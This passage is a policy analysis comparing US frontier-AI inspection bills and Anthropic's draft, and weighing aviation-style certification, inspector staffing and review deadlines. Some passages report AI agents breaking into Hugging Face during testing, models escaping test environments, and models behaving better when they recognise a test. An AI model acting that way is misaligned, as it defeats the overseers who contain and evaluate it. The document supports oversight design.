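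The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected to this in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The group also complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. This gap is significant because an IVO that sees only what managers show it may need an employee to point out what is missing.

In September, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits and more examination of models before deployment. The groups also wanted states to keep the right to go further than Congress.

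The revised FRONTIER Act meets the last of these demands. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it no longer preempts stronger state laws, and that the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act don't either. Illinois could therefore keep its audit, and other states could add inspections before release. But the revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards and is the least prescriptive of the three. Without a fixed standard, even an assessor with excellent access would have to decide how much danger was too much.

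### The MONITOR Act

The MONITOR Act, proposed by Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to license advanced models. A developer could not release such a model without the regulator's approval. If it refused to cooperate, it could not sell the model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it could keep selling while the government sued.

Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The administration had ruled out compulsory licensing a month earlier, so no law set out what the government could ask for, how long it could take or how a developer could appeal.

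A licensing law could settle those questions, but it would work only with enough skilled staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a different proposal, in which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. Developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on CAISI's capacity to keep up. If the MONITOR Act's regulator were short of staff, it would have to either delay safe models or approve models it had barely examined.

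Licensing also gives an administration leverage that it could use over companies for reasons unrelated to safety. The law would need to specify which findings entitle a developer to approval and to let the developer challenge a refusal.

Compulsory testing before release has had Republican support. In 2025 Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed a Department of Energy programme to test the most powerful models before developers could put them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

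Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, also called "truly independent monitors" inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions and said that legislation should require all companies to have them. Monitors would complement a licence, because they could see a dangerous model long before the developer applied to release it.

### The SAFE AI Act

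The SAFE AI Act would station government evaluators at frontier AI developers, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed.

Government evaluators would not need a developer to rehire them, which would remove the main conflict of interest in the FRONTIER Act. They could still face political pressure and, like the inspectors at Davis-Besse, might not recognise the importance of what they saw.

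According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would let the government impose civil penalties and use emergency powers to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Jacobs argued that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. Maloy said companies should show they had "done their homework" before their models are widely used, and that the bill would bring in outsiders to check that work.

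Beyond inspection, the draft would make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if it became law in mid-2027, evaluators might not arrive until the end of 2028. Starting the evaluators' work before the other measures would be worth considering, since METR and others already have staff inside some of these companies.

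### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a developer and its models. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

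Registration is a weaker check than the FRONTIER Act's licence, because an evaluator would not first have to show the government that its methods were adequate. The reporting deadline is also looser, because evaluators would have 72 hours from completing their assessment to report an imminent danger, while an IVO would have 72 hours from identifying it. Under Anthropic's wording, an evaluator that found the danger in the first week of a two-month assessment could wait seven more weeks to report it.

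Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), officials would first have to prove the risk to a court. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could act first and the developer could go to court later. Letting the Secretary act first is safer for the public when a danger is imminent, but harder on the developer if the Secretary is wrong.

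Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic defended its proposals as "sensible policies" that it had advocated openly since June. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

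Even this draft would make outside evaluation a federal requirement, which no current law does. Its weakness is that the evaluators would depend on developers for income, and the government would have little power to act on the evaluators' findings.

### California's bills

SB 813, a California bill that state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let approved private bodies certify AI developers, but it failed. Its original version encouraged developers to seek certification by offering them some protection in lawsuits, whereas the federal bills would make inspection mandatory.

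*California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a December 2026 proposal to station independent safety auditors inside the companies building the most advanced models. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses AB 1, a bill introduced on 7 December, saying it would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would probably have blocked a state requirement for outside auditors, but the revised version would allow a stronger one.

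### How the proposals compare

The FRONTIER Act's terms in this table are those of the July text.

| Proposal | Who chooses the inspector | Who pays | What the inspector may see | When | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The developer | The developer, whatever the result | Records, staff and systems, as reasonably necessary | Every year | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
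| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer, under rules still to be written | The same, with narrower limits on security restrictions | At least every six months | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
| MONITOR Act | The government | – | – | Before release | The new regulator, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The government | – | Evaluators work inside the company | Mostly from 18 months after enactment | The government, in an emergency |
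| Anthropic's draft | – | The developer may pay, whatever the result | – | Periodically | The government, if it convinces a court |

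## How well the aviation model fits AI

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should require AI testing and be able to block dangerous releases, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the company proposed an FAA-style testing regime. Some parts of the aviation system would transfer to AI almost unchanged, but others depend on things AI lacks, above all a settled idea of what counts as safe.

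### What carries over

An aircraft manufacturer must show that its design complies with the rules before airlines can fly the aircraft. This burden of proof would suit AI because outsiders know so little about a new model. Developers already make much of this case in their system cards and risk reports. METR has found weaknesses in some of Anthropic's reports, but no rule stopped Anthropic from selling the models they covered. Making inspection a condition of release would change that. This would require a new law but no new technology.

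Checking that the released product matches the one tested should be easier for AI than for aircraft. Wings from the same factory differ slightly, but a model's weights can be copied exactly, and an inspector can use a digital fingerprint of the file to check whether anyone has altered it. The inspector would need to record the filters and other software separately.

Withdrawing approval could be quick, since a developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* reports that the Trump administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable in June because of security fears. It argues that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get approval. The holder of an aircraft certificate normally gets reasons for a revocation and can appeal, and the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that restrictions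 on AI models need the same protections. If a developer has published a model's weights, however, nobody can recall the copies, so the inspection before release has to be stricter.

Aviation's practice after accidents is also worth copying. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds the comparison most informative for incident reporting, because aviation offers a way to separate reporting a fault from liability for it and to leave investigations to an independent authority. The paper warns that no earlier system of regulation is a complete template for AI.

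### No agreed standard of safety

An FAA inspector can check a wing against a rule that states how much load it must bear, but AI inspectors have no such rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* found no universally accepted criteria detailed enough for auditing frontier systems.

Aviation sets numerical limits on acceptable failure. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of no more than 10^-9, or one in a billion, per hour of operation. The paper adds that no recorded airliner crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under the industry's standard, DO-178. That record is little evidence of safety when software correctly follows a dangerous specification, as happened with MCAS on the 737 MAX.

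Aviation engineers can calculate whether a system meets the one-in-a-billion limit from its design and tests of its parts. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, by the 3/n rule, or more than 340,000 years of continuous operation. Suppose a system fails only if two independent parts fail in the same hour, and tests show that each part fails about once in 100,000 hours. The chance of both failing is then 10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10, which is within the limit. Nobody can yet do this calculation for a frontier model, because it has no separate parts with known failure rates.

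Aviation also has trouble certifying its own neural networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review which concluded that no single method can certify machine learning at every level of criticality. Mathematical proof, monitoring during use and limits built into the design each meet only some of a regulator's objectives. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that aviation's requirements can transfer to the documents that specify how AI systems should behave, but not to whole AI systems.

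A regulator could still start with a narrow standard, much as the FAA writes special conditions for a new feature. It could choose a few clearly dangerous abilities, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and set the pass mark before the test. This would leave large gaps. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. An inspector could report evidence on those risks, but an official would have to judge it without a pass mark.

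Developers also need to be able to read the standard. The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and objects that no outside expert can catch errors. In October the government had still not published its wider testing framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was unclear which models the framework covered. A regulator could publish what a model must not be able to do while keeping its test questions secret.

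### Constant updates and countless uses

An airliner design can stay in production for decades, but an AI developer may replace a model within months and adjust the deployed system every week. Aviation's distinction between minor and major changes would help, because automated tests could clear small updates quickly and leave inspectors to concentrate on large ones.

Small updates can add up to a large change without triggering a new inspection. Suppose a rule requires an inspection whenever an update raises a model's score on a hacking test by at least 10 points. A developer could release five updates that each add 4 points, for a total of 20, and never trigger the rule. The regulator should therefore compare each update with the last version that inspectors examined in full.

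AI's range of uses is a harder problem. An airliner carries people and cargo, while the same AI model can be used to write a school essay or attack a network. Carpenter (2024) argues that a simple approval system would fit frontier AI badly, partly because the regulated product is hard to define and the harms are deeply uncertain.

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the technology company Databricks, objects to regulating models by their capabilities at all. His argument is the title of his 2026 essay, *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*. The comparison with people is weak, because nobody can copy a person a million times and rent the copies to strangers. Governments also restrict products such as explosives because of what buyers could do with them. But Stoica's objection is a good reason to limit compulsory inspection to a few severe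 harms. The authorities that already oversee hiring or medicine can deal with uses of AI in those fields.

Approval could also come with limits on use, as it does for aircraft. A regulator could approve a model for a small group with good security but not for the general public, much as Anthropic chose to do with Claude Mythos Preview.

### Danger before release and during tests

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, so an inspection tied only to release would have come too late. Aviation partly addresses this problem by requiring an experimental certificate before a prototype can fly. An AI regulator could require developers to get permission before connecting a highly capable model to the internet or letting it work unsupervised on company systems. Since the model would still be unfinished, the inspector would mainly check how well the developer could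 contain and monitor it.

Deciding when this duty begins would be difficult. A prototype aircraft has an obvious first flight, but a developer's staff may start using a checkpoint gradually, first for small jobs and later for long ones. A rule based on what the model can access would be easier to enforce than one based on when its training ends.

Some models behave better when they recognise a test. A wing can't do this, so cars offer a closer comparison. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers who measured the exhaust on the road found far higher emissions. AI inspectors can similarly compare test results with records of real use, and white-box access lets them look for signs that a model has recognised the test. Volkswagen cheated deliberately, but a model may learn this behaviour without its developer intending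 it, so a developer could submit a misleading test result in good faith.

### How many inspectors there are and how many AI needs

No public count exists of frontier releases or of people qualified to inspect them, so any estimate is rough. The Institute for Security and Technology counts about five frontier developers. In 2026 Anthropic introduced at least five models or pairs of models: Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Fable 5 with Mythos 5, their 5.1 versions, and Opus 5.5. If the other developers matched that pace, they would together release about 25 a year, including Anthropic's. CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations between August 2024, when it signed its first agreements, and May 2026. That is about 23 a year, although it may have evaluated some models more than once.

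Stein and colleagues asked 11 experts from AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits how many people it would take to inspect one model if the risks proved serious. Standard benchmarks would need one to three people for a week. Four more demanding kinds of work would each need 10 to 100 people for a month:

- attempts by subject experts to draw out dangerous abilities
- deeper tests of what the model can do and tends to do, with white-box access
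- studies of how people use the model
- studies of its wider effects on society

Doing all four for 25 releases would take 1,000 to 10,000 person-months a year, or roughly 80 to 830 full-time staff. Many updates would not need all four, and AI tools may have reduced the work since the experts gave these figures in early 2024.

A comparison with aviation gives a similar result. Stein and colleagues estimate that the FAA had about 1,800 people doing this kind of work. They scale this number to the US generative AI industry, whose size they put at $25 billion, and get 600 to 900 people. They call their estimates rough, and an industry's revenue is a poor guide to how many inspections it needs. Still, both methods suggest that a large jurisdiction could need hundreds of inspectors.

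The supply of qualified evaluators is probably smaller than that. The EU's AI Office had about 40 people working on AI safety before August, and the teams that Apollo Research and METR have placed inside developers have six members each. Including UK AISI, CAISI and smaller groups, there may be a few hundred qualified evaluators worldwide, but this number is a guess. They work for many different organisations.

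In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) calls CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic assessment. If each specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads, the budget would pay for 50 specialists, with nothing left for computing. The Institute for Security and Technology says the House discussion draft of June 2026 implied about $100 million a year, which would pay for about 330 specialists.

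Funding alone would not be enough to recruit these people. The institute says the expertise sits largely inside the AI companies, so a government evaluator would have to hire their former staff. This is mostly true of the skills needed to train a frontier model or get its best performance in a test. But the people who know most about pathogens, power grids or classified threats often work in universities and government. *Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests training academics as auditors, and giving recent company employees narrow technical tasks without letting them lead an audit.

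The FAA defends delegation by pointing to the thousands of extra staff it would otherwise need. An AI regulator with five developers to inspect would need far fewer, so it would have a weaker excuse for letting developers inspect themselves.

### How much delay a review would cause

The UK's AI Security Institute needs several weeks for its deepest tests, and the EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The June executive order allows the US government up to 30 days, or about 21 business days. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, an earlier draft allowed 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14. Fourteen days would be too short for the institute's deepest tests.

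The public can wait longer for a model than the review takes. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the 30 days come before a developer shares its model with trusted partners, and that general release usually follows that sharing. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wants reviews to finish within "a few days or a few weeks", according to Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (2026).

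When inspection delays a release, people who could use a better model to find software flaws or develop medicines have to wait, and foreign developers outside the system could gain ground. Developers lose less ground to each other if they all face the same review. They could also give inspectors early checkpoints, so that much of the review happened during training, as FAA reviews overlap with an aircraft's design. Inspectors might then need only a short final period to confirm that the finished model matched what they had already examined.

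### A review that cannot stop a release

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but not block its release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even because it lacked staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

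Under such a rule in aviation, a manufacturer could deliver an aircraft even after the FAA found its wing too weak. If the FAA were busy, the aircraft could carry passengers before the tests were finished. In its clause-by-clause markup of the blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. Publishing the findings would pressure a developer, and lawsuits could follow a disaster, but neither would undo the damage.

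A deadline of this kind requires spare review capacity, because releases also come in clusters. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them. Suppose CAISI had two teams that could each review one model a month. They could review 24 models a year, nearly enough for 25 releases, but if all three of these models had reached CAISI together a month before launch, one would have gone out unreviewed.

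OpenAI's approach is meant to prevent a single government office from holding up every new model indefinitely. The institute accepts that goal and suggests giving CAISI a fixed extension when it runs late. The FDA's rules offer another solution. A company may begin a drug trial if the FDA doesn't object within 30 days, but it may never sell a drug just because the FDA missed a deadline. Automatic permission is reasonable for a trial because a trial exposes few people and the FDA can stop it. An AI law could similarly let a developer share an unreviewed model with a small, monitored group after a missed deadline, but still require a decision before general release.

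### Public or private inspectors

Stein and colleagues' comparison of nine regimes gives some guidance on who should do this work. The regimes ranged from aircraft certification and medical software to company accounts and radio devices. They rated each regime as low, medium or high on factors such as the possible harm to outsiders, the cost of checking claims and the secrecy of the information. When they could not measure something directly, they used a simple substitute. For example, they used the length of technical standards to estimate uncertainty about risks. They then compared these ratings with how much of the work public bodies did in each regime.

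On a scale from 1 to 3, the average rating was 1.43 for accounting, 2.43 for aviation and 2.66 for cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies did much more of the inspecting in aviation and nuclear power than in accounting. The researchers gave advanced AI a range of 1.7 to 2.86 because its risks and future market are uncertain. The low end of that range is closest to the rating for accounting, and the high end is above the rating for nuclear cybersecurity.

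The study leaves open which regimes work best. It also counts aviation as an industry where public bodies are heavily involved at every stage, even though the FAA delegates much of its work. A regime can look public on paper even when private staff make most of the findings.

For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests of critical risks that need grey-box or white-box access or sensitive information. Private firms could audit governance and security and run simpler black-box tests, under public oversight. The Institute for Security and Technology goes further and questions the need for private assessors. It argues that governments usually certify private assessors when there are too many assessments for governments to do themselves, which is not the case with five developers. It also suggests that government assessors might be quicker to set up and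 more independent, but allows that a mixture of government and private assessors could make sense if the number of model versions grows.

*Frontier AI Auditing* favors a market of private auditors because governments may lack the skill, staff and flexibility to keep up. To keep these auditors honest, it proposes an oversight body like the PCAOB, which inspects financial auditors. The body could pay more than government salaries and revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. Despite these advantages, private auditors would need protection from pressure to please developers, and the paper calls for urgent research into other ways of paying them.

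Both papers see a place for private firms, so they disagree less than they seem to. With about 25 releases a year, a well-funded agency could plausibly run the most sensitive tests itself and leave much of the routine work to private auditors. Government research centres could add capacity, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests using those that already work for the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure facilities, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money.

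### The securities industry's self-regulator

Some supporters of private oversight want to copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American securities brokers, inspects them and can expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. An essay in Lawfare proposes a similar body that every AI company above a certain size would have to join. This body would focus on catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure.

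The Cato Institute criticises this plan by pointing to the history of its model, stock exchange self-regulation. In 1934, Congress left the exchanges largely to govern themselves, with the SEC able to step in if needed. Self-regulation proved inadequate in places, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions. The private bodies still do much of the daily work, but they have gradually come to resemble part of the government.

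On constitutional grounds, US courts let private bodies help with regulation only if public officials keep the final authority. If an AI version of FINRA could keep a model off the market, it would need close government supervision, appeals and formal procedures. These would take away much of the speed that was supposed to justify using a private body.

Cato instead proposes several specialised private evaluators, each under an agency that already knows the subject. A cybersecurity evaluator might answer to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and a biology evaluator to the health department. CAISI would decide which models were covered and set minimum testing requirements.

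This could bring in expertise that a single AI regulator would struggle to keep. But it would spread the few AI specialists across more organisations, and no existing agency is the obvious one to handle the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. Competition between evaluators could also help developers find a lenient one, a danger that Cato acknowledges.

Cato's argument is stronger on the power to stop a release. Private bodies can design tests, run them and recommend what to do next, but a decision to keep a model off the market should come from a government agency, or take effect only after a prompt review by one.
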